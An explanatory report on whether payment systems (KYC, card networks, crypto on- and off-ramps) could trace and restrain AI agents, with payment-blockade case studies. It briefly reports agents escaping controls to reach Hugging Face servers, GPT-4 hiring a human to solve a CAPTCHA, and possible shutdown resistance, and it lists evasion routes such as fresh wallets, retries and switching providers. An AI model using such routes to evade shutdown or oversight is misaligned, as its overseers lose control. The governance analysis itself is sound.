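# Financial controls as a check on autonomous AI agents

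## How payment systems tie money to a named person

Banks, card networks, payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges can ask who a customer is, watch what the customer does and decline to move funds. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require financial firms to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, so that an investigator who finds a payment can trace it to a person. In the United States, these rules are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers them.

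Legislators wrote these rules for human customers and the companies they own, but software now spends money too. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human input, using tools such as browsers, code and payment accounts. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for and who is legally responsible for it. Some people propose using financial controls to keep every agent's money traceable to an accountable human and to cut off agents that misbehave. How far that could work depends on what the payment system records about people, and at which points.

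### Opening an account

*Subpart B—Programs* of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires a US bank to obtain a person's name, date of birth, street address and identification number before opening an account for them. For an American, the identification number is a taxpayer number. The bank can verify the person's identity within a "reasonable time" after the account opens. It may look at a driving licence or passport, or compare the person's answers with a credit bureau's files, and it must form a reasonable belief that it knows who the person is. If it cannot, its written procedures must specify when staff should refuse the account, close it or report the person. The bank keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

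Lawyers call these checks customer due diligence, more commonly known as "know your customer" (KYC). Besides verifying the customer's identity, the bank must understand what the account is for so that it can notice when the activity stops fitting the customer. An AI agent has no date of birth or taxpayer number, so it cannot fill in the form on its own behalf. The customer has to be a human or a legal entity such as a company.

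A company's bank must look for its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. In the United States, FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define these as everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it, which gives between one and five names. Indirect stakes are added together, so someone with 20% through one holding company and 16⅔% through another counts as owning 36⅔%. But if a company has five equal shareholders, none of them reaches 25%, and the bank only has to record the one manager.

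Whoever opens a company's account gives the bank the names of the company's owners, and that person need not be an owner. The company may not name nominees, people who lend their names to hide someone else, but the bank may rely on the representative's answer unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. The bank must verify that the named people exist and are who the company says they are, for which a photocopied licence can be enough. The rules require much less checking of whether those people own the company. Since February 2026, the bank may also skip identifying and verifying owners when an existing company customer opens another account, unless doubts arise or the bank's own risk procedures require a new check.

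Banks also screen customers and payments against sanctions lists, in which governments name people and organisations that their citizens and firms may not deal with. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the main lists. Screening works only for names already on a list, and a true match generally obliges the bank to freeze the money or reject the payment.

### A card purchase, from tap to settlement

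The woman now has a debit card and uses it to buy a $60 pair of headphones from a web shop in Oregon. Her bank is the issuer, the firm that gave her the card and manages her account. The shop takes cards through an acquirer, a financial firm that connects merchants to the card network, or through a payment facilitator, which signs up small merchants and deals with the acquirer for them. The shop's payment request goes through the acquirer and the network to the issuer, which checks her balance and its fraud signals and approves or declines the payment within seconds. The money usually moves from the issuer to the acquirer and on to the shop a day or more later, in a step called settlement.

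No one in this chain has all the information about a payment. *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, describes who knows what. The table also shows what each firm can refuse and its reporting duty under American law.

| Firm | Whose identity it holds | What it can refuse | Duty to report suspicion |
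|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer (her bank) | The cardholder | The payment, the card, the account | Yes |
| Card network | Issuers and acquirers | Access to the network | No |
| Acquirer (the shop's bank) | Merchants it signs up directly; otherwise the facilitator | The merchant or the facilitator | Yes |
| Payment facilitator | The merchant | The merchant | Depends on its legal status |

A card number, or a token that stands in for one, accompanies the purchase. An investigator working from the shop's records must first find out which firm issued the card, then get the cardholder's name from that firm, such as by subpoena. The opening digits of the number identify the issuer, but the networks do not publish their official directories, and the bank identified may only be sponsoring another company that dealt with the customer. The draft guidance would have the firms in the payment chain supply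 the right name and location on request. Prepaid cards are harder to tie to a named person because issuers sometimes do no due diligence on the holder and one registration can cover several cards.

The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires American banks to file suspicious activity reports on transactions that total $5,000 or more, singly or together, if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that someone has arranged the payment to evade the rules. The requirement also covers payments that have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for the customer, if the bank has looked into the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank must file within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it has no suspect, and must not tell the customer about the report. If a laundering scheme is still under way, the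 bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

The rule produces information for investigators but does not require the bank to stop the payment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026) puts filings under the Bank Secrecy Act at almost 28 million in fiscal year 2024, including routine reports of large cash transactions. FinCEN's resources the following year were about $300 million, or roughly $11 per filing. An office with that budget can hardly examine each report as it arrives, so much of the reports' value must come from investigators searching them once someone is already under investigation.

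### Legal duties and house rules

The law treats card networks slightly differently from banks. eCFR's *Anti-money laundering programs for operators of credit card systems* has required them since July 2002 to run AML programmes, which chiefly concern the institutions they admit. A network must guard against admitting an issuer or acquirer that would open the system to launderers or terrorists, but it has no general duty to identify each cardholder. FinCEN's *31 CFR Part 1028*, which contains the rules for these operators, leaves reserved and empty the sections that, in the rules for banks, set out the duty to report suspicious transactions.

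Most of what a network or processor demands of merchants is set by contract. These private rules cover which kinds of business may take cards, how many disputed charges are too many, what evidence a shop must keep, and when an acquirer has to drop it. A bank that skips its identity checks breaks the law, but a processor is usually free to drop a lawful shop because it dislikes the trade or fears a fine from the network, so long as its contract allows the decision. A refusal required by law and one made under private rules may look identical to the shop, but the remedies differ. A legal duty has a published text and a regulator, while a shop refused under a private rule may be able to do little more than write to customer service.

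The two sets of rules also rely on each other. FATF's draft guidance exempts card purchases from some of its requirements, and it determines what counts as a purchase by using the meaning of "merchant" in the card networks' operating rules.

### FATF and the travel rule

The FATF Recommendations, adopted in February 2012 and last amended in June 2026 (FATF, 2012), are a standard that countries undertake to implement in ways that suit their own legal systems. FATF cannot legislate, so national parliaments and regulators write the binding law. FATF and its regional partners, which together cover more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026), send assessors to judge how well countries have implemented the standard and publish the findings. FATF can put countries with serious gaps on its "grey list", which tends to make foreign banks warier of them. In June 2026, it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and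 Iraq to the list and removed Algeria and Namibia (Plenitude Consulting, *FATF publishes outcomes from June 2026 Plenary*, 2026).

FATF can press countries to change their rules, but its influence is limited, as the American record on company ownership shows. It criticised the United States in 2006 and again in 2016, when it called the lack of timely access to ownership information a fundamental gap. Congress responded in 2021 with the first federal requirement that companies report their beneficial owners to the government. FinCEN lifted that requirement for domestic companies in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

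One of the standards, Recommendation 16, is the travel rule, which requires names to travel with the money. FATF (2025) announced a revised version in June 2025 that sets out what information must accompany cross-border transfers between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros. If the woman in Ohio sends $2,000 to her brother in Portugal, the transfer must carry her name, address and date of birth, which her bank has to verify, along with his name and at least his town and country. For transfers within one country, an account number or transaction reference is enough, provided the bank can produce the rest within three business days.

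Under FATF's revised Travel Rule, card purchases remain exempt from the full requirements, though the card number must still accompany them. The exemption covers only purchases, so if someone uses a card to top up a digital wallet that can pay other people, the top-up counts as a transfer and the full requirements apply. Countries have until the end of 2030 to put the revision into effect. CGAP's *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule* calls this a notable departure, since FATF's changes normally apply at once.

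### The same payment in crypto

Now suppose she pays a designer abroad in a stablecoin, a crypto token that a company issues and promises to redeem for a dollar. She first exchanges bank money for tokens at a crypto exchange. This step is called the on-ramp, and identity checks apply much as they do at a bank. FATF brought exchanges and other crypto service providers into its standards in October 2018 and set out their duties in June 2019. Congress later added "value that substitutes for currency" to the Bank Secrecy Act, a phrase that can cover digital assets.

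She then withdraws the tokens to a self-hosted wallet, a crypto address whose secret key she holds herself. Software creates one in seconds by picking a very large random number as the key and computing an address from it, and no one has to approve it. The exchange's records tie her name to the address that received the withdrawal, but if she moves the tokens to a second address, no firm has to record who owns it.

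To make a cryptocurrency payment, the payer's wallet software signs a transfer with the payer's private key. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared public ledger, check that the signature is valid and the balance is sufficient, then add the transfer. They do not check who signed. The ledger contains no names, but anyone can read both addresses, the amount and the time, which is far more than an outsider could learn about a bank transfer. Investigators identify the people behind addresses mostly by tracing the tokens to a firm that has verified its customers' identities.

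Major stablecoin issuers can freeze the tokens at an address, much as a bank can freeze an account, and they have done so with stolen funds. They generally know the names only of customers who buy from them or redeem with them directly, so an issuer may freeze a wallet without knowing who owns it. Bitcoin has no issuer and no equivalent way to freeze funds.

To turn the tokens into euros, the designer sends them to an exchange that has checked her identity, sells them there, and has the proceeds paid into her bank account. The exchange serves as her off-ramp and can refuse or report the deposit. When tokens pass directly from one exchange to another, the travel rule requires the sending exchange to pass on the names of both parties. A transfer between two self-hosted wallets involves no firm to which this duty could apply. The designer may not need the off-ramp for a long time if she can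 find people who accept the tokens as payment.

### How an AI agent comes to spend money

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it the user's card. The user types the number into the agent's browser, or leaves the browser logged in to a shop that has the card on file, and the issuer may see what looks like any other online purchase. Mastercard Agent Pay is a more formal version. *SoK*, a survey of agent payments (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), describes it as giving the agent a tokenised card credential that it may use within limits on its delegated authority. The human on record is the cardholder, whose full details the issuer holds. Using a token should not break that link, because FATF expects issuers and acquirers to be able to recover the original card number. Identifying the cardholder does not by itself show whether an agent made the purchase, which new rules for agents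 try to address.

Every purchase under Agent Pay goes through its own card authorisation. Zhang and colleagues count this as a weakness, since an agent that makes hundreds of tiny payments incurs the overhead each time. It is useful to anyone who wants to restrain agents, because the issuer can decline each purchase.

An agent may instead draw on a company's account, through a company card or a connection to the company's bank, for example. The bank then has a record of anyone who owns 25% or more of the company and of one senior manager, all as described by the company's representative. Its file may not name the engineer who started the agent or the employee who gave it the task. In a firm of twelve people that hardly matters, because the manager can ask around. In a large firm, the bank's record leads to the organisation, which then has to find the responsible person from its own logs.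 If the company exists only on paper, the accuracy of the record depends on the representative's honesty.

The remaining route is a self-hosted wallet whose key the agent's software can use. Under x402, one of the protocols in the survey, an online service replies to a request with a price and an address, and the agent repeats the request with payment attached, so the exchange itself needs no card or bank account. The wallet's owner can still set limits. Some wallets are small programs on the blockchain that check each payment against rules, such as a cap on total spending, before allowing it. These limits bound the possible loss, but a manipulated agent can still make bad payments within them, which Zhang and colleagues list as misuse under valid authorisation.

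When an agent pays from a self-hosted crypto wallet, no human is on record by default. If an exchange keeps the wallet for a customer, however, the exchange has identified that customer. A developer may hold a copy of the key to a self-hosted wallet and be able to empty it at will, but the ledger does not show whether such a copy exists. An investigator would look for the exchange where somebody bought the first tokens, or for the account that pays for the agent's server. That account may be the better lead if the tokens came from another self-hosted wallet or the agent earned them by selling a service.

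## The proposal to govern AI agents through their access to money

Peter Denton's September 2025 essay *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* proposed using the payment system to watch and restrain AI agents. Denton works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division. His essay appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff publish their own views, which may challenge its official line.

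Denton starts from the difficulty of switching an agent off. Agents can run across several cloud services and countries at once, so there is often no single machine to unplug, and he thinks there may be good reason to expect some of them to resist shutdown. He therefore sees value in being able to monitor, suspend or refuse an agent's payments.

### From chips to payments

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI target the chips that developers need to train a model, before any agent built on that model exists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for targeting chips. Outsiders can detect a large cluster, because it fills a data centre and can draw dozens of megawatts. Whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. The number of chips and their speed are easy to measure. A few companies dominate key stages of chip production.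 A trained model is much harder to control, because anyone can copy its files at almost no cost once they are public.

Denton treats access to money as a form of "unhobbling", a term he borrows from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for changes that make a trained model much more capable without much extra computing power, such as better prompts or the ability to run code. An agent that can pay can hire people for the parts of a task it cannot do, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertising to influence what people think of AI. Denton cites a 2023 case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

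A bank can suspend an agent's account and restore it a week later, whereas a developer may struggle to remove a skill that a model learned in training. Denton calls this approach "reversible unhobbling". Society would give agents a powerful tool that it can withdraw, and it could relax the rules if the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

He claims that finance has the same four properties that make chips governable. Payments are quantifiable because they come in exact amounts, detectable because they leave records with financial firms, and excludable because those firms can refuse a customer. Finance is concentrated because money flows mainly through a few large institutions, such as clearing banks, card networks and exchanges.

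The comparison between controlling payments and controlling chips is loose. Card purchases pass through a few networks, but the cardholders' names are spread across many issuing banks. Also, a developer needs thousands of chips to train a large model, while an agent needs only one firm willing to process its payment.

### Five tools and a second tier

Denton imagines a two-tier financial system, in which people keep their present freedom over their own money and agents operate under tighter rules. He suggests five tools:

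- compulsory registration of the wallets that agents control
- closer management of application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which one program sends instructions to another
- limits on what an agent's wallet may pay for, or caps on the number or value of its payments
- systems that flag unusual payments by agents and pass them up for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations

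Most of these measures depend on registration, because a bank cannot apply special caps to agents unless it knows which customers are agents. An owner can let an agent pay without registering it by typing a card number into the agent's browser. "Know your agent" schemes try to supply the missing information. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a later post on the same blog and also a personal view, describes these schemes as fragmented. Some agent identity standards work only with particular card networks, and the approaches are inconsistent.

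Denton's list draws on Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* for building safeguards outside the agent as well as training it to behave. They compare training to driving lessons, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. One of their proposals is identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company, then links that identity to an agent or its actions. A trusted firm could keep the identity private and release it only for legal action, much as number plates let the police find a car's owner without showing the owner's name to other drivers.

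Much of the infrastructure that Chan and colleagues describe would need to be widely adopted before it became useful. Agent IDs, for example, help only if other parties recognise them. Finance has a head start because banks already identify customers and have legal duties to monitor their transactions. Denton leaves open who would hold the new powers. A central bank might control the emergency powers where financial stability is at risk, and consumer regulators might run the register, or governments might create a new authority for agents.

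### Panopticons and chokepoints

Denton takes his claim about concentration from *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They describe economic networks as nodes, such as banks, joined by ties. A few nodes tend to collect far more ties than the rest, because a newcomer gains most by joining the system that everyone else already uses, and each newcomer makes that system more attractive to the next. Once most members depend on these few nodes, a competitor has to persuade many members to switch at the same time.

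A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also restrict or penalise other people's use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs suitable domestic institutions, such as an agency with the legal power to demand records or order a firm to cut someone off.

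The main financial example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It sent its first message in 1977 and by 2016 served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992, FATF asked for access to its records to trace illicit money. SWIFT refused, arguing that it carried messages, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT found this especially hard to resist because it kept a copy of them in Virginia. The Treasury then used the records to trace terrorist networks.

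Governments began using the chokepoint against Iran in 2012. In January, a campaign group called United Against Nuclear Iran complained to SWIFT that Iran was using the system to finance its nuclear programme. In February, the US Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT itself. In March, the European Union banned financial messaging services to targeted Iranian institutions, and SWIFT disconnected them. This locked Iran's major banks, including its central bank, out of the international payment system. Getting the ban lifted became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations.

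Denton can fairly cite this as proof that a refusal at a hub can hurt a powerful target. But the targets were licensed banks with known names and long-standing relationships, which could not quickly reappear under new identities, whereas an agent can create a new self-hosted wallet in seconds. The ban also took joint pressure from the United States and the European Union. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted without American pressure, and think the United States might have struggled to act against concerted European opposition.

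Their other case, the internet, shows that a government can monitor a network without being able to block people from using it. American agencies collected vast amounts of data from cables and technology companies, but the government largely refrained from using those hubs to cut people off. It had few legal means of ordering companies to block access, and it saw an open internet as serving its interests. A government could likewise have excellent records of what AI agents buy but no quick way to stop them.

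### Denton's answer on crypto

Denton acknowledges that an agent can hold a crypto wallet and pay without a bank, but argues that most meaningful economic activity, such as hiring people and buying supplies, still depends on the regulated financial system. Agents will therefore have to exchange crypto for ordinary money, and regulators can monitor the on-ramps and off-ramps between the two. He also expects decentralised finance to develop hubs of its own, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers, though he warns against dismissing crypto's potential to stay decentralised.

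Farrell and Newman are less confident about this. They expect governments and firms to look for ways around a hub when others use it against them. They cite Russia's reported interest in a blockchain payment system, which they write could make chokepoint strategies less effective. Most users may still gather around a few convenient exchanges while the users regulators most want to stop go elsewhere.

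*Private Again* (2026) raises a different difficulty. Bitcoin concealed who was paying, so regulators could concentrate on the points where people bought and sold it. An agent that shops for someone using cryptocurrency or single-use virtual card numbers can conceal the whole transaction, including what the person bought. The article suggests that agent providers might keep audit trails and release them only when a court authorises it, which would move part of the identification duty from the bank to the provider.

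### What has to be true

Denton's argument rests on five premises, some of which he states and some of which he leaves implicit:

1. Agents need money to act at a scale that matters.
2. The money passes through a small number of firms.
3. Those firms can find out who is behind a payment.
4. Learning the name or blocking the payment changes what the agent does, soon enough to matter.
5. Other people can bear the cost of the controls.

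Denton insists that agents without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale, at least in today's economy. Some agents are designed to depend on money. Bankless, a crypto publication, describes an open-source agent called Automaton, made by a project named Conway, that checks its own wallet balance as it runs and conserves resources when the balance is low. Its program stops when the balance reaches zero, so anyone who could cut off its income would eventually stop it.

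Other agents can do a lot without paying. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that copy themselves to new servers, points out that several hosting companies offer free tiers good enough to run one. An agent can also steal what it needs. In 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and reached the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies the incident as unauthorised resource acquisition. When an agent breaks into a computer instead of renting one, there is no transaction for a payment firm to refuse.

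How concentrated payments are depends on which firms one counts. Two card networks may handle most card purchases in a country, but an agent refused by one bank can try another or look for a seller who accepts crypto. Past payment blockades give some evidence of how many firms must refuse a customer for a blockade to work. Firms' ability to identify the person behind a payment also varies, especially when the customer is a company.

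The premise about changing behaviour combines traceability and control, but a purchase can be traceable without being controlled. In Denton's own example, a *Washington Post* journalist's OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him first. The cardholder and the shop were both known, but the purchase still went through. Munday stresses that people who deploy agents retain legal responsibility for what the agents do, which may make owners more careful. This responsibility helps less when the owner did not expect the action, or when the harm is done before anyone reads the card statement.

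Financial controls can take effect too late, even inside a single company. After two incidents in which agents misused access to cloud services, InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, noted that alerts tied to particular actions can fire when an agent starts a server, while budget controls take effect only at invoice time, after the server has done its work. A card issuer that authorises each purchase can act earlier, but only if the agent buys things one at a time and has not already obtained credit.

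### How far do imperfect checks add up?

Denton writes that "enforcement need not be perfect" as long as the network is centralised enough to make bad behaviour sufficiently difficult, and the argument depends heavily on that condition.

Suppose a bad payment has to pass five checks at different firms, and each check catches 20% of the bad payments that reach it. The other 80% go on to the next check. If the checks are independent, the share that survives all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so together they catch

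1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Out of 1,000 bad payments, five rather poor checks would stop about 672.

If the agent can instead send all its payments by a route with only one such check, the share of bad payments caught falls to 20%. The five checks on the first route still work, but no bad payments reach them, so adding a sixth would achieve nothing. Regulators would do better to improve the weak route or close it, which is why Denton's argument depends on the money passing through a small number of firms.

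The 67% figure also assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that a bad payment that slips past one check is no more likely than any other bad payment to slip past the next. Firms that share information can easily break this assumption. If all five screen payments against the same list, they will catch the same 200 payments and miss the same 800, so five checks catch no more than one. The assumption also fails if one firm checks less carefully because it trusts another to have looked, or if the agent learns to make its payments resemble ordinary shopping, which makes them more likely to pass every check.

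Retries weaken the checks further. If an agent can resubmit a blocked payment and face the five checks afresh, 70% of its payments will get through within three attempts. But repetition can also help the enforcer. An agent that makes ten payments through a single check, with a 20% chance of blocking each one, has an 89% chance of at least one refusal, again assuming independence. If the firm closes the account after a refusal, even a weak check will stop the agent fairly soon, unless the agent or its owner can easily open another account.

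The same arithmetic applies to legitimate payments. If each of the five checks wrongly refuses 1% of them, about 4.9% will be refused somewhere along the route. In a system with a million legitimate payments and 1,000 bad ones, the checks would refuse about 49,000 legitimate payments to stop 672 bad ones. Firms can reduce the damage by reviewing refusals or asking the customer to confirm, but this takes staff and time and loses some of the speed that made the agent useful.

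### Computing power, model access and hosting

Cutting off an agent's money may also be the wrong approach. A typical agent needs a model to choose its next step and a computer to run the program around that model. The companies that supply the model and the computer can often intervene more directly than a bank can.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already control the use of the AI models they provide. Fifteen of twenty possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict that use have some commercial version in production. Providers meter each request, link it to an account, limit how many requests the account can make, and suspend customers who break the rules. Anthropic's lowest tier, for example, allowed 50 requests a minute in May 2026. These controls exist mainly for billing and preventing abuse, but they would also restrain an agent.

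OpenClaw is an open-source framework for building agents that sends requests to a model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, so an agent can copy them to a new server in a moment. If the agent uses a commercial model, the model stays on the provider's computers, and the agent has to pay for every call.

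Suppose an AI agent starts sending fraudulent emails. It has $200 of prepaid credit with its model provider and uses $8 a day. If the bank blocks its card, the agent can continue for 25 days before it needs to top up. If the provider cancels its access key, the next request fails and the agent stops within seconds, unless it can use another model. The provider may also be able to read the requests to see what the agent is doing, subject to its privacy terms, while the bank sees only a payment to an AI company.

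Ansari notes that a provider's account check usually falls short of the identity checks that financial law requires. If the account is in a false name, investigators may be able to trace the card used to pay for it to a person whose identity a bank has verified. In this case, the bank can help trace the owner, but the model provider is better placed to stop the agent.

Each point of control has its own way round:

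| Who refuses | Immediate effect | How the agent or its owner might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | The customer cannot build a new cluster | Chips already sold, or rented computing power |
| Model provider | The agent's next request fails | Another provider, or a model it can run itself |
| Hosting company | The agent's program stops | Another host, or a copy made earlier |
| Card issuer or exchange | The agent cannot add funds by that route | Unspent credit, another account, or direct crypto payments |

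Customers can split their purchases of computing power much as they can split payments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that a customer refused by one cloud provider may spread its work across several others, or across countries. Banks are already required by law to check and monitor their customers, but customer checks at cloud companies face legal objections. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics have judged these checks incompatible with privacy rules, and questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

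Controlling access to models works well when a cooperative company provides them, but poorly when people run their own. Ansari rated seventeen of the twenty mechanisms inadequate against a state that deploys a model itself, and the other three only partly effective. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create a similar gap on a smaller scale, because no provider can meter the requests or cut off access when someone runs one on their own computer.

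Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes AI companies experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need to continue. Money could be one of those resources. For an agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the hosting bill may be the only regular payment that anyone can refuse. If the owner moves the agent to a home computer, the only remaining bill may be for electricity.

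## Payment blockades from WikiLeaks to Steam

Denton's argument depends on payment firms being able to stop someone by refusing to deal with them. Since 2010, card networks and processors have refused to serve several websites, usually without a court order. None of the targets was an AI agent, but the cases give some idea of how quickly a refusal takes effect, how much it harms the target and how the target gets around it.

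### How WikiLeaks lost its card payments

WikiLeaks publishes leaked documents and relies mainly on donations. In late November 2010, it began releasing about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. On December 4, PayPal blocked the account of the Wau Holland Foundation, a German charity that collected money for WikiLeaks. Two days later, the banking arm of the Swiss post office closed an account belonging to WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, saying he had given false information. MasterCard and Visa had stopped handling payments to WikiLeaks by December 8, and Bank of America and Western Union also stopped.

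No court had ordered the firms to do this (Daly, 2014, *Internet Privatization, WikiLeaks, and Free Expression*). They mostly relied on their contracts. MasterCard invoked a rule against "directly or indirectly engaging in or facilitating any action that is illegal", according to Emirates 24/7. A PayPal vice president said the company acted after seeing a State Department letter to WikiLeaks about the illegality of its activities (Satter and Lawless, 2010, *Hackers strike at MasterCard to support WikiLeaks*). PayPal was more careful in its written statements, where it accused WikiLeaks' source, rather than WikiLeaks itself, of probably breaking the law. The United States had charged neither WikiLeaks nor Assange with any offence.

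On January 12, 2011, Peter King, chair of the House Committee on Homeland Security, asked the Treasury to cut off WikiLeaks and Assange formally by adding them to its sanctions list. The Treasury refused that Friday because it lacked evidence that either met the legal criteria, CBS News reported. By then, a few companies had been blocking payments to WikiLeaks for more than a month, which had much of the effect that a sanctions listing would have had.

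### What the blockade cost

Donations to WikiLeaks fell from more than €1.3 million in 2010 to €139,400 in 2011 and almost €69,000 in 2012, according to Wau Holland's accounts, as reported by Computerworld. Donations were down about 89% after one year and 95% after two. WikiLeaks spent €660,500 in 2011, so it was drawing on its reserves. It suspended publishing in October 2011, and Assange told reporters that the blockade had "destroyed 95% of our revenue", according to the BBC.

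Assange's figure compares what WikiLeaks received with what he believed it could have received, and the accounts suggest that the blockade caused only part of the shortfall. Donations were exceptionally high in 2010 because each of four large releases brought a surge. Wau Holland received about $960,000 by bank transfer that year, slightly more than through PayPal, according to Truthout. Bank transfers remained possible after the card networks left, and Deseret News reported that €400,000 arrived that way in December 2010 alone. But if all routes together brought Wau Holland only €139,400 in 2011, bank transfers must have fallen by around 80% or more, even though the card networks had no control over them. Public interest had probably faded, and some donors may have been wary of an organisation that American banks were avoiding.

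The blockade hurt small donations most. The average donation in 2010 was $35, which a supporter could send by card in a minute. A transfer to a European bank account took more effort, and the fee could use up much of the donation. WikiLeaks would have needed about 26,000 donations of $35 to cover its spending in 2011.

A shortage of money could stop WikiLeaks from operating. In late 2009, before any blockade, it took its website down for five months because it could not pay for hosting. But the blockade was too slow to keep the cables from the public. When Amazon stopped hosting the site, WikiLeaks moved to other servers, and copies appeared elsewhere online. It kept releasing cables until September 2011, when it published the entire file. The lasting damage was to its later work. Its spokesman said that the lack of resources and the turmoil around the organisation had kept it from accepting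 new documents for much of that year.

### Bitcoin and other ways round

WikiLeaks began taking bitcoin in 2011. Bitcoin Magazine estimated in 2016 that its public address had received about 4,000 bitcoins, worth roughly $177,000 when donors sent them. Most arrived in 2011 and 2012, when a bitcoin cost less than $10. The $177,000 would have covered only about an eighth of what WikiLeaks spent in those two years.

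WikiLeaks kept most of its bitcoin, which became much more valuable. In October 2017, Assange thanked the US government for a blockade that he said had pushed him into an investment with a return of more than 50,000% (Shen, 2017, *Julian Assange Says He's Made a 50,000% Return on Bitcoin*). Bitcoin had given WikiLeaks a small income that payment firms could not block, but WikiLeaks could not have counted on the enormous gain that followed.

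In July 2012, WikiLeaks announced that donors could again use Visa and MasterCard through a French gateway. It claimed that the networks' contracts barred them from directly cutting off merchants in France. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, began collecting donations for WikiLeaks the same year. MasterCard reversed its position in 2013. In December 2017, the foundation's board concluded that the blockade was over and had probably been over for some time. This uncertainty is a sign of how informal the blockade was, since no authority had declared it or had to lift it.

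### The case against Valitor

WikiLeaks' most successful legal challenge concerned a contract in Iceland. In October 2010, DataCell, an Icelandic hosting company, agreed to collect donations for Sunshine Press Productions, which operates WikiLeaks. DataCell arranged for Valitor, the local partner of Visa and MasterCard, to process the card payments. According to Daðason (2015), in *Wikileaks collectors' request denied*, Valitor closed the gateway without notice on July 8, 2011, just as donations were starting to arrive.

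DataCell complained to the European Commission that the card firms were acting as a cartel or abusing a dominant position. In late 2012, the Commission issued a preliminary decision not to pursue the complaint. It reasoned that DataCell could still process payments for other customers, and that even DataCell's departure would hardly affect competition in such a large market. It also thought the card firms probably had a legitimate interest in avoiding criminal liability and damage to their brands. Daly thinks the decision shows how hard it is to settle a free-expression dispute through competition law alone.

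The contract claim, however, succeeded. An Icelandic court ruled in July 2012 that Valitor had broken contract law and ordered it to reopen the gateway within 14 days or pay 800,000 kronur for each day of delay, Finextra reported. Valitor appealed, but the Supreme Court upheld the ruling on April 24, 2013, and called the refusal "baseless", according to American Banker's *Iceland’s Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*. Valitor then resumed processing.

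DataCell and Sunshine Press also sought damages, which took another six years. On April 24, 2019, the Reykjavik District Court awarded them 1.2 billion kronur, about $10 million, according to *Based on the conclusion of the District Court* (2019), an announcement by Valitor's owner, Arion Bank. Valitor paid that year. The award was about eight times what WikiLeaks had spent through Wau Holland in 2011 and 2012 combined, but it came nearly eight years after Valitor closed the gateway, longer than most small organisations could wait.

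### Backpage and the sheriff's letter

Backpage was a classified advertising website with a large "adult" section, where some advertisers sold sex. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had sued a similar site, Craigslist, but a federal judge threw out the case in 2009. He targeted Backpage's payments instead. On June 29, 2015, he wrote to Visa and MasterCard asking them to "cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards on such sites. Within two days, both networks had stopped handling payments for all of Backpage, including its advertisements for flats and jobs.

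Backpage sued Dart. *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart* (Posner, 2015) describes how he persuaded the card networks to drop the site. Dart cited the federal money-laundering statute and reminded the networks that financial institutions must report suspicious transactions, a duty that card networks do not have. A memo by his staff had suggested mentioning the companies' potential liability and "hefty fines". The day after the letter, his communications director told Visa that the tone of the next morning's press conference would depend on whether the company dropped Backpage. One Visa employee wrote to another that the sheriff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail".

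A county sheriff had no authority to punish Visa, but the card networks had little reason to resist him. Backpage's revenue in 2014 was $135 million, and the two networks earned only a small fee on each purchase there. Their own combined net revenue was more than $22 billion. A single prosecution or a week of bad publicity could easily have cost them more than they would ever earn from the site.

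The appeals court ruled for Backpage on November 30, 2015. Under the First Amendment, officials may try to persuade a company to drop a customer, but they may not threaten legal sanctions to suppress speech. The judges barred Dart from coercing payment firms and ordered him to send them a copy of the injunction. They could not make Visa and MasterCard resume serving Backpage, since neither was a defendant. Visa had also said in an affidavit that it never felt threatened.

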